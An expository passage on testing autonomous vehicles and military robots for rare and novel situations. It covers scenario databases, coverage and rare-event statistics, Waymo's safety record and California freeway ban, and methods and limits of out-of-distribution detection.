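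Different databases also describe the same situation in different ways, which makes them hard to search or combine. The EU project SUNRISE developed a common framework for assessing the safety of automated vehicles. According to CORDIS, the EU's portal for research results, the framework consists of a method, a set of tools and a data framework, and the project presented the final version in June 2025. SUNRISE is thus mainly a way of using scenarios rather than another large database. CCAM's *SYNERGIES* describes a follow-up project that applies the framework to link existing collections, including Safety Pool, ADScene and StreetWise. The databases stay separate, but users can access all of them through one platform.

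ISO 34502, a standard published in 2022, sets out a process for evaluating safety with scenarios. It sorts critical situations into three groups by their cause: conditions that hinder the vehicle's perception, such as glare; actions of other traffic, such as cutting in; and conditions that affect the vehicle's control, such as ice. Engineers can then search each group systematically. The standard's safety goal covers only situations that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so a vehicle that meets it may not handle every situation.

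Much of this method would work for military robots. The three levels of description are as useful for a launcher as for a truck, and glare, an ambush and mud fit the three kinds of disturbance reasonably well. The content is harder to transfer, because builders of road scenarios can take much of their vocabulary from traffic regulations and construction standards, but an enemy follows no published manual for placing launchers. "Reasonably foreseeable" is also a much weaker standard when an enemy is trying to do something unforeseen. Carmakers lose little by sharing a scenario about a dangerous junction with their competitors, while an army that shares its scenarios risks showing the enemy which situations its machines have never practised.

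### Changing the missile's range between battles

Builders can turn one idea, such as the longer missile range in Scenario Zero, into many entries. The simplest method is to choose a fixed range for each level of difficulty, as Chadwick and colleagues did in their first tests. They planned to switch to drawing the range from the three normal distributions mentioned earlier (means of 50, 55 and 60 km, standard deviations of 2, 2.5 and 3 km), so that each battle would be slightly different.

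Suppose the jet's usual route passes 52 km from one launcher and stays far from the other. The table shows how often the missiles can reach it there.

| Difficulty | Fixed range | Jet within reach, fixed range | Jet within reach, random range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 km | Never | 16% of battles |
| Medium | 55 km | Always | 88% of battles |
| Hard | 60 km | Always | 99.6% of battles |

With fixed ranges, the medium and hard levels give the same result for a jet that never changes its route. Random ranges add cases just above and below 52 km, which show whether an agent keeps a sensible margin or has only learned a new fixed distance. They also make the levels overlap, so an easy missile outranges a medium one about 6% of the time, and a medium missile outranges a hard one about 10% of the time. Builders can avoid this overlap by using uniform distributions, which have a strict minimum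 and maximum.

Random ranges require more battles. To estimate an agent's success rate to within about 5 percentage points, testers need up to 385 battles per level, or 1,155 for all three. The choice of distribution also limits which scenarios the tests are likely to include. A 75 km missile is five standard deviations above the average for the hard level, so it would appear about once in 3.5 million hard battles.

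Chadwick and colleagues run such tests with SOLVE, a framework from the American research organisation CUBRC that controls existing simulators, including AFSIM. A campaign in SOLVE is a series of battles in the same simulated environment. SOLVE runs each campaign from a configuration file that specifies what varies, so the builders don't have to write and store each battle separately.

A campaign might have 100 battles and proceed like this:

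1. In the first 40 battles, the missile range stays at 50 km. SOLVE varies ordinary things, for instance by placing an aircraft at a random point inside a box on the map.
2. After battle 40, SOLVE changes the range, say to a value from the medium distribution. The ordinary variation continues.
3. Testers compare the agent's results before and after the change.

The first 40 battles let the agent form an expectation and give the testers a baseline. Their ordinary variation matters because if all 40 were identical, an agent could detect the change by treating any difference as new. It would then raise false alarms in a real campaign, where no two missions are the same.

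Testers also have to decide whether to tell the agent about a change. Chadwick and colleagues describe changing the range "assumed" for a weapon to simulate the arrival of new intelligence. If the agent receives that intelligence, the test measures whether it can replan. If only the missile changes, the agent has to discover the longer range for itself, which is a harder problem and the one the agent failed to solve in Scenario Zero.

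At the easy level, an agent could get credit for understanding the novelty without noticing it. An agent gets 1 point if it destroys the store without losses, and Chadwick and colleagues treat this score as a sign that it detected and correctly characterised the novelty. But on the route 52 km from the launcher, the missiles can't reach the jet in 84% of the easy battles, so an agent could fly its old route in those battles and still win. The planned additional measures should help, since they include the share of trials in which the agent detects the novelty correctly and how many battles that takes.

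## Measuring what a scenario database leaves out

Safety Pool's 250,000 scenarios and Avengers Labs' five million frames count what each collection contains. An army deciding whether to send a machine into combat needs to know how often the machine will meet something the collection lacks. Testers can't list the missing situations, because they would add any they could identify, but they can sometimes estimate how common or dangerous those situations are. To do so, they can count combinations of known factors, types of situation seen only once, or missions without a failure, or deliberately search for failures.

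### Every pair of values in under an hour

Testing every combination in the battle with ten factors of five values each would take 18.6 years, but many faults don't depend on all ten. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a web server in which a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused roughly 40% of the failures. Pairs of values caused another 30%, and almost 90% involved three values or fewer. If combat software fails similarly, testers can find most of its faults by running every pair or triple of values at least once.

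A covering array is a list of test runs that includes every pair of values at least once. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each of those has 25 pairs of values, so the list must cover 1,125 value pairs. One run covers 45 of them, because it sets all ten factors at once. The list needs at least 25 runs, because any two factors alone need that many. Ten factors need a few more, but 50 runs are enough and take less than an hour. Covering every triple takes at least 125 runs. NIST (2016), the US standards institute, contrasts covering arrays with the orthogonal arrays of classical experiments, in which each combination has to appear equally often. Orthogonal arrays don't exist for every set of factors, while covering arrays always do and never need more runs.

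The same idea gives a score for a database that already exists. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* points out that any set of tests covers some proportion of the possible combinations, whether or not anyone designed it to. For pairs, the score is

coverage = value pairs that appear in at least one entry / all possible value pairs.

A database with 900 of the 1,125 pairs scores 80%. NIST studied a set of spacecraft tests with 82 variables, which form 3,321 pairs of variables. It found that the tests included every possible combination of values for 82% of those pairs, which leaves about 600 pairs with at least one combination missing.

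Programmers usually measure coverage as the share of the code that their tests execute. This doesn't work for a neural network, which does much the same arithmetic for every image, so a single picture can execute all of the code. NIST therefore suggests that coverage of the inputs may be the only way to judge whether an autonomous system's tests are adequate. In *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) make the more modest claim that such methods can add confidence.

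Like the full set of combinations, the score covers only the listed factors, so a database that omits missile range can still reach 100%. A factor can also be missing when all the objects in a scene are ordinary. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, then drive on once the person has let go and crossed. If the person is holding the pole up, he is a construction worker, and the car must wait until he turns the sign. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but somebody has to think of listing whether the pole is fixed.

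### Situations that appeared only once

Suppose that patrol robots have logged 1,000 encounters, and analysts have sorted them into types, such as "truck blocks the road" or "goats on a bridge". Some types appear hundreds of times, and 60 appear exactly once. A formula by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together as codebreakers in the Second World War, estimates the chance that the next encounter is of a type not yet in the log:

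*P*(new type) ≈ *N*₁ / *n* = 60 / 1,000 = 6%,

where *N*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and *n* is the number of encounters.

This works because each encounter in the log can be compared with the other 999. In exactly 60 cases, the others don't include its type, so the next encounter should be of a new type about 6% of the time. This estimate doesn't require guessing what the new types will be. A robot that has 20 encounters per mission would then meet at least one new type on 1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 71% of its missions.

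The formula applies to logs of what machines encountered, not to a database that people have assembled. Safety Pool rewards its members for distinct scenarios, so many of its entries could be the only one of their type even if the database covered almost everything that happens on roads.

The estimate also depends on how finely the analysts sort encounters. If they use only "person", "vehicle", "animal" and "other", no type appears just once and the estimate is zero. It rises to 100% if they record the exact colour and position of everything, because each encounter is then its own type. They need to fix the categories before counting, preferably separating encounters that call for different behaviour. Even then, the 6% includes harmless encounters, such as goats, as well as dangerous ones, such as mines.

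Military logs have a worse problem, because a drone destroyed by a new weapon may send back no record, so the log omits some of the encounters that matter most. Armed forces also discard data. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, report that US warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day. The technology chief of the Navy's surface forces says the Navy captures "minuscule percentages" of it. The estimate will be too high if crews keep mainly unusual events and too low if they keep mainly routine ones.

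### Three hundred missions without a failure

Testers can also ignore types altogether and count failures. If a machine fails with probability *p* on each mission, and the missions are independent, the chance of *n* missions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

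After 300 missions without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, they need about 3 million missions without a failure. If one of *n* missions fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so testers need about 475 missions in total to get back to 1%.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's rate is no higher, its developer would need about

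3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If deaths did occur at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by themselves at the time, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving before they released them.

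Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since driven 271 million miles without anyone at the wheel. It drove those miles largely as a passenger service, so the evidence came after release, as Kalra and Paddock's argument implies it must.

This method doesn't require anyone to list factors. If the trials resemble later use, a strange situation that comes up in 1% of missions will come up in about 1% of trials, whether or not anyone thought of it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini accepts Kalra and Paddock's conclusion and states its assumption that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. But Project Maven, for example, had several software updates in just over a week. Strictly speaking, each new version starts again at zero missions, although engineers can often argue that a small update leaves most of the old evidence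 valid.

Failures are also not always independent. When many cars stall in the same city-wide event, as Waymo's did in a San Francisco blackout, testers should count the stalls as closer to one failure than to hundreds.

### Making rare events common

Most test miles contain nothing dangerous. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, identify this as the root of the long-tail problem: critical events are too rare, and there are too many variables, for engineers to learn much about them from ordinary driving. Engineers can use importance sampling, which means making dangerous events common in a simulator and then correcting the results for their increased frequency.

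Suppose that a launcher drives towards the jet in one battle out of 10,000, and that the agent loses the jet in a tenth of those battles and never otherwise. The true loss rate is one in 100,000. Testers make the launcher drive towards the jet in half of the simulated battles. In 1,000 battles this happens 500 times, and the agent loses 50 jets. Each loss then counts for much less than one, because the testers made its cause 5,000 times as common as it really is:

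estimated rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *F*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ) = (1/1,000) × 50 × 0.0001/0.5 = 0.00001.

Here *F* is 1 if the agent failed in battle *x*ᵢ and 0 if it didn't, *P* is the real probability of what happened in that battle, and *q* is its probability in the tests. This method gives the right answer with 1,000 battles. Without it, testers would need about 5 million battles to see 50 losses.

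Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), used AI to choose *q*. They trained a neural network to decide when one of the surrounding cars should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, while all the others drove as people do in recorded traffic. Ordinary training fails at this because nearly all the data are uneventful. In a separate experiment on provoking crashes, they therefore deleted the 99.3% of steps when no crash was near and joined up the rest. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining 0.7%, after learning nothing useful when trained on all the data. In one crash, three cars boxed in the car under test.

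On a simulated two-lane highway, the method needed about 91,000 runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, compared with 190 million runs using natural traffic, a speed-up of roughly 2,100-fold. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the test traffic as in natural traffic, but after weighting, the two estimated crash rates agreed. The same test traffic also worked for a second model of driverless car without further training. For trips of 25 kilometres, the speed-up fell to about 940-fold.

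Feng and colleagues then put a real Lincoln on two test tracks and fed its software virtual cars that moved around it. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on the highway track and 117 on the urban one, whereas natural traffic would have required more than 20 million runs on each.

All these estimates depend on *P*. If launchers really drive towards the jet in one battle out of 100, the calculation above gives a loss rate a hundred times too low, however many battles the testers run. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), an earlier study of this kind, defines its target as the probability of an unsafe outcome "under standard traffic conditions". Feng and colleagues could learn *P* from large datasets of recorded traffic. They varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road but not the weather, so their result excludes crashes caused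 by fog. They believe that others could add weather with enough data.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest way to make a system fail and does not try to estimate a rate. A search program chooses disturbances one after another, such as sensor errors or other vehicles' moves. It earns a reward when the system fails and pays a penalty for each unlikely disturbance. In effect, it maximises

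*P*(*x*₁) × *P*(*x*₂) × … × *P*(*x*ₖ)

over all sequences of disturbances that end in a failure. If a jet crashes after one sensor fault with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or after three ordinary errors of 1 in 20 each, the search should prefer the three errors, because together they have a probability of 1 in 8,000. That is useful to an engineer, who can now fix something. It doesn't reveal whether the system has two such weaknesses or two thousand, and the search can use only disturbances that somebody has programmed into the simulator.

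### Koopman's heavy tail

Finding and fixing failures one by one may not make a machine steadily safer. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) uses two imaginary fleets to show why. Each fleet meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, so each meets about 1,000 surprises in a billion test miles.

| | Light tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise that exist | 100 | 100,000 |
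| How often each kind occurs | Every 100 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | Practically all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after engineers fix every kind they saw | Very many | 1.01 million |

In the second, heavy-tailed fleet, engineers fix about a thousand separate problems but barely reduce the failure rate. Both fleets have the same failure rate before the repairs, so counting failures can't distinguish them, but the Turing and Good formula can. In the light-tailed fleet, hardly any kind of surprise appears exactly once, so *N*₁/*n* is close to zero, while in the heavy-tailed fleet it is about 99%. A developer who keeps a careful list of surprises can therefore find out whether a fleet is light-tailed or heavy-tailed.

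Real roads presumably lie somewhere between the two. Suppose half the risk comes from 50 fairly common kinds of surprise and half from 50,000 very rare ones, with the same frequencies as in the table. The first billion miles and the repairs that follow double the distance between surprises to about 2 million miles. The second billion adds about 1% to that distance, so early progress in this case is a poor guide to later progress.

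Koopman's example assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise, and his argument largely depends on this assumption. A network that has learned to avoid a ladder on the road may also avoid a mattress. If the 100,000 kinds formed 1,000 families of 100, and repairing one member repaired its whole family, a billion miles would reveal about 63% of the families, and the distance between surprises would grow to 2.7 million miles. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post that summarises Koopman's position, accepts that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help, but still concludes that vehicles will need some way to detect surprises.

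In the later essay, Koopman is less hopeful about repairs. He cites March 2026 reporting that a school district tried and failed to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses, and he suspects that end-to-end trained systems are hard to correct once they have learned a bad behavior. He also thinks catching enough rare cases is "easily a decade away", if anyone can do it at all. This is one expert's forecast, and Waymo's crash record is the best evidence against it.

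### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) gives the distance as 271 million driverless miles and notes that the advantage was larger for pedestrians and cyclists. The figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. With that many crashes, chance alone can't explain the gap. The comparison is Waymo's own, but an independent study covering roughly 50 million miles also found that Waymo crashed less often, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*,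 2026).

Two months after Waymo's announcement, California banned its driverless cars from all freeways in the state. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the ban on 11 November, calling the freeway operations an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

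The safety record and the ban are compatible, because an average over all miles barely reflects a rare condition. Suppose one in every 100,000 miles Waymo's cars drive is through a closed work zone, and the cars are a hundred times as likely to injure someone there as elsewhere. In 271 million miles, they would drive about 2,700 such miles and cause about 0.2 extra injury crashes, too few to notice among 185. The regulator looked at the incursions themselves, which happened where people were working on the road. Koopman's remark that "getting lucky doesn't scale" makes the same point about near misses.

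Waymo had encountered problems with construction zones before. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. The latest incidents happened despite the earlier restrictions and corrections, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). A database could contain thousands of closures and score well for coverage, yet the car could still drive into the next one. Before the cars return to the freeways, Waymo has to show that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This requires evidence of how the cars perform, rather than how many scenarios Waymo has tested.

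Waymo's record is good evidence that a machine can perform far better than people on average in an open world, even with some rare cases unsolved. It is no evidence that a machine would perform as well in war, where an enemy can make those rare cases common. Road crews don't put out cones to trap driverless cars, but an enemy who knew the cars handled cones badly would put them on as many roads as possible.

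### When the other side reads the results

All four methods assume that future missions will resemble past ones in some respect. This is a reasonable approximation for traffic, which changes slowly, but in war the opponent has a reason to make the assumption false.

| Method | What has to stay the same | What an opponent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Combination coverage | The factors that matter | Add one that nobody listed, such as a laser that blinds cameras |
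| *N*₁/*n* | How often each type occurs | Use a rare type on every mission |
| 3/*n* | The machine and its missions | Study the machine's successes and change tactics |
| Importance sampling | The probability of each event | Choose the event that makes the machine fail |

Suppose a ground robot completes 3,000 test missions without a failure, which puts its failure rate below 0.1%. The enemy then tries twenty tactics against it and finds one that defeats it half the time. Once all enemy units use that tactic, the failure rate is 50%. The original calculation was correct, but only for missions that no longer take place. Test results may go out of date fastest for successful weapons, because the enemy has the most to gain from defeating them.

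Battlefield data goes out of date for the same reason. Steckler and Winter-Levy write that it loses value as conflicts change character, and that Ukraine's partners need a continuing stream of it to keep their models current. They also doubt that American and Israeli combat data could replace Ukraine's, because it comes largely from overhead surveillance and from operations against weaker opponents. A small, recent archive from the relevant war may therefore be more useful than a large one from a different war.

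The speed of ageing is what a planner needs to know, and it surely differs between kinds of data. A tank's hull looks much the same for decades, its paint can change overnight, and tactics fall somewhere in between. As an illustration, take a database that covers 90% of what a machine meets today, and suppose that the enemy replaces 5% of those situations each month. After a year without updates, it covers

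0.9 × 0.95¹² ≈ 49%.

An army can directly measure what its scenario database leaves out by checking each month's encounters against the database before adding them. If the share of encounters that match an existing scenario falls from 90% to 70% in a month, the enemy has probably changed something, and test results from before that month deserve less trust. The check always detects changes somewhat late, and it misses the encounters of drones that were destroyed.

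Testers can also add an opponent to a test by giving a team of soldiers the machine and time to beat it, as the Marines did with the Squad X detector. If a team tried 30 independent tactics and none worked, the 3/*n* rule would put the chance that its next tactic would work below 10%. That limit would apply to an enemy only if the enemy's ideas were no better than the team's.

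## Detecting that a situation is new

In combat, a machine will meet some situations that are missing from its scenario database, and it will have to use its own sensors and models to detect that they are new. Detecting this doesn't settle what the machine should do next, but a machine that fails to detect it, like Scenario Zero's agent, has no reason to slow down, withdraw or ask someone.

### "None of these"

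An ordinary classifier can't report that something is new, because its answers come from a fixed list. If the list is "tank, truck, rock", the softmax formula divides 100% among those three labels whatever the picture shows, and the software picks the label with the largest share. *An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images* (2015), a study of infrared pictures, points out that such a classifier always mislabels objects of a kind absent from its training.

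Consider a classifier that sorts vehicles by length alone. The cars in its training data are 4 to 5 metres long and the tanks 6 to 8 metres, so it draws the border halfway between them, at 5.5 metres. Everything longer is a "tank", including a 15-metre bus. In 2013, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the name "open space" to the region far from any training example. They proposed measuring how much of it a classifier claims:

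*R*(*f*) = ∫_*O* *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫_*S* *f*(*x*) d*x*.

Here *f*(*x*) is 1 where the classifier's output is "tank" and 0 elsewhere, *O* is the open space, and *S* is a large region that contains both the open space and the training tanks. This ratio, the open-space risk, is the share of the region labeled "tank" that lies far from any known tank.

If *S* runs up to 50 metres and open space begins half a metre beyond the longest training tank, the classifier labels a 44.5-metre range as "tank". Open space makes up 41.5 metres of that range, so the risk is 93%. Scheirer and colleagues add a second, upper border. Placing it at 9 metres reduces the "tank" range to 3.5 metres and the risk to 14%, and the classifier now answers "none of these" for the bus. Classification with this extra answer is called open-set recognition.

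A classifier could cut open-space risk further by accepting only the exact lengths in its training data, but it would then reject most real tanks. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise the sum of the open-space risk and a weighted count of errors on known examples. Open-set recognition can reject only objects that look unusual in the measurements it uses, so this classifier would still accept an 8-metre combine harvester as a tank, because that length is ordinary for a tank.

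### Four ways to score strangeness

Most detectors score how unfamiliar an input is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. They differ mainly in what they base the score on.

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, the largest softmax value, with an alarm when it is low. As the farm machine in the recognition example showed, confidence can stay high on odd inputs. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the raw scores *z*ᵢ themselves, through a quantity called energy:

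*E* = −log[exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)].

High energy means no class fits well. The tank, with raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, and the farm machine, with −6, −9 and −10, both have a confidence of 94%, but the tank has an energy of −4.1 and the farm machine +5.9. Energy doesn't help with a strange object with scores of 12, 3 and 0, because its energy of −12 makes it look more familiar than the tank.

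Liu, Owens and colleagues tested both scores on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also wrongly accepted 51% of unfamiliar ones with the confidence score and 33% with the energy score. Training the network on extra unfamiliar pictures cut the energy score's figure to 3.3%. But such training may make a network less accurate. When Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to be unsure about extra pictures in a similar way, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures fell by more than 10%.

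Distance detectors compare an input's features, the numbers that the network calculates just before its final scores, with those of the training examples. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

*d*(*x*) = min over classes *c* of (*x* − *μ*_*c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*_*c*),

where *x* is the list of features, *μ*_*c* is the average for class *c*, and Σ describes how much the features normally vary and vary together. With one feature, this is just the squared number of standard deviations from the nearest class average. Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, turn a related distance into a probability that the input is unknown. An ordinary network was 100% confident that a meaningless artificial image was a baseball. Their method, OpenMax, reduced the probability of "baseball" to zero. They expect it to fail on a picture of a hammerhead altered to pass for a great white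 shark, since the two produce such similar patterns.

Training also does nothing to make a network learn features that its task doesn't require. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar picture only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance, because the features that separate cats from trucks don't distinguish dogs from cats.

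A third approach trains several models on the same data and checks whether they disagree. With *H* as the entropy of a prediction (0 for a certain answer, 1 bit for a 50–50 choice between two), the usual measure is

disagreement = *H*(average prediction) − average *H*(individual predictions).

If one model gives "tank" a 90% probability and another gives "truck" 90%, the average prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both models predict 50–50, the disagreement is zero. The picture is ambiguous, but each model's prediction already reflects that. This measure can fail because models with the same training can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues add that disagreement shrinks as the training data grow, although strange inputs don't become any rarer.

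The last family checks what happens against what the machine expected. One score is the surprise,

*I* = −log₂ *P*(what happened),

where *P* comes from the machine's model of the world. An event with a predicted chance of 1 in 2 scores 1 bit, and one with a chance of 1 in 1,000 scores about 10. *RC-NF* (2026) applies this idea to robot arms, by learning how the arm and the objects it handles normally move together and flagging improbable movements.

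Only the last of these is well suited to Scenario Zero:

| Detector | Could it have noticed the longer range? |
|---|---|
| Confidence or energy | Probably not: the route 52 km from the launcher looks as safe as ever |
| Distance from training features | Not before the launch; afterwards, if one feature is how far a missile has flown |
| Disagreement among models | Not if all of them learned from battles with 50 km missiles |
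| Predicted against observed events | Yes, once a missile flies past 50 km |

The warning would come too late for the first jet, because a missile travelling at a kilometre per second covers the last two kilometres in two seconds. But the warning could save later jets, even if no sensor tracked the missile and the agent learned only that a jet was lost. Suppose that one jet in 100 is lost for ordinary reasons, that nine in ten are lost if the enemy has changed something important, and that the agent initially gives such a change a 1% probability. Each loss multiplies the odds of a change by 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, so the probability rises to 48% after the first loss and 99% after the second.

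To detect that a situation is new, the agent needs only an entry for "something has changed", not the idea of a 60-kilometre missile. This entry is much like McCarthy's unnamed "somethings" that might stop a rowboat. The agent must also remember earlier battles, which a program that starts each mission afresh can't do.

### 585 alarms, 90 of them real

When new situations are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a patrol robot has 10,000 encounters, 100 (1%) of them new, and its detector catches 90% of new situations and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. The detector catches 90 of the new encounters and misses 10, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. The crew gets 585 alarms, of which only about 15% are real.

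Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The table shows how, assuming that the scores of familiar and new encounters follow bell curves of equal width.

| Familiar encounters flagged | False alarms | New ones caught | New ones missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,980 | 98 | 2 | 5% |
| 5% | 495 | 90 | 10 | 15% |
| 1% | 99 | 73 | 27 | 42% |
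| 0.1% | 10 | 43 | 57 | 81% |

The best row depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the second of the four rows is best, and if it is only 10 times as bad, the third is. The same robot may therefore need a different threshold when it carries a gun than when it carries water.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common new situations are, and the enemy can change that overnight. If 30% of encounters become new, the detector in the second row raises 2,700 real alarms and 350 false ones, so 89% are real. A crew that learned to ignore the alarm during a quiet month would then be ignoring it when most alarms are real. A sudden rise in the number of alarms is good evidence of a change.

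(The 90% is also generous for some methods. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar pictures, scores based on confidence, energy and the like missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. At that rate, the patrol robot's crew would get fewer than 40 real alarms among some 530.)

Machines that check continuously also risk a false alarm at every check. A monitor that runs ten times a second and errs once in 10,000 checks raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious readings in a row, but this delays real alarms. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), a study of robot monitors, therefore evaluates them on both the share of successful runs with a false alarm and the average time they take to detect a failing run.

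### What no detector can learn

Perhaps a better detector would avoid these trade-offs. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that there are limits to this. If a share *α* of encounters is new, a detector's overall risk is

*R* = (1 − *α*) *R*_in + *α* *R*_out,

where *R*_in is its error rate on familiar inputs and *R*_out its error rate on new ones. They call detection learnable if some training method that sees only familiar examples gets as close as one likes to the lowest possible risk, given enough examples. The method has to do so for every pairing of familiar and new data that might occur.

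Their first impossibility result is that detection is not learnable if nothing rules out overlap, where the same input can come from either the training distribution or a new one. Suppose a drone has been trained on footage of farmers, and a fighter now carries a hoe and behaves exactly like a farmer. A detector that accepts everyone makes no errors on farmers, and one that rejects everyone makes none on fighters, but no detector can avoid both kinds of error. The best compromise depends on how many fighters there are and how they behave, which the drone can't learn from footage of farmers.

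Detection can fail even without overlap, because any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the examples don't show whether the situations in a gap are familiar or new. For a standard type of neural network, Fang and colleagues prove that detection in this setting is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets that condition, but the number of possible pictures is so large that this offers little reassurance. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they extend the impossibility results to a measure that involves no threshold, so tuning the threshold carefully does not avoid the problem.

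These worst-case results rule out a single method that works everywhere, but other methods may still work under stated conditions. One such condition is that a single detector can be nearly optimal on both familiar and new data, for every possible kind of new data. Another is a minimum distance between familiar and new data.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show how the second condition helps. Suppose familiar missile ranges lie between 30 and 50 km, and any new range is more than 2 km away from all of them. The detector accepts a range if it lies within 2 km of a training example and flags everything else. It never misses a new missile, and it raises no false alarms once every familiar range is within 2 km of an example. Five well-placed examples are enough. If each missile were described by ten such measurements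 instead of one, the detector would need at least 5¹⁰ examples, or about 9.8 million. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data often have convenient properties of this kind.

War makes those properties less dependable. Camouflage, disguise and decoys are meant to make new things look as much like familiar ones as possible, ideally indistinguishable from them. A detector may reliably flag a vehicle type it has never seen and still accept a fighter dressed as a farmer as familiar, and more training on farmers would not change that.

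Li and colleagues raise a more practical objection, that most detectors measure something other than whether an input is new. A low-confidence score means that the classifier is unsure which label to choose, and a large distance means that the features are unusual. Adding an "anything else" class to the training doesn't solve the problem either. They taught a network to separate keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters. Larger networks with broader training do better, but on a hard set of pictures even the largest they tested left an error of over 5% that no detector using its features could remove.

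They also point out that raising an alarm is often the wrong goal. If a tank detector still works in light fog, it should keep running, and flagging every foggy image would only add to the 495 false alarms.

### Familiar parts in a strange combination

Some dangerous scenes contain nothing unfamiliar. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a real case in which a car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. They were real traffic lights, switched off, on the back of a truck. The car had detected them correctly, so a detector for unknown objects would have found nothing wrong. The study converted each scene into a text description and asked a language model whether anything in it could cause trouble. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) paired such a model, which is slow, with a fast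 detector that runs all the time.

Newer systems use vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, define the anomaly through relationships between objects:

*A* = 1 if some pair (*o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ) has a relationship *R*(*o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ) outside the expected context *C*; otherwise *A* = 0.

Traffic lights and trucks are both common, but one does not expect a truck to be carrying a traffic light. The model supplies *C* from its general knowledge, so nobody has to write it by hand, as was done for Cyc. The model first describes the road, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately, then uses those descriptions to assess the whole scene. This raised the share of anomalies found by about 18.5 percentage points compared with asking only whether the scene was abnormal.

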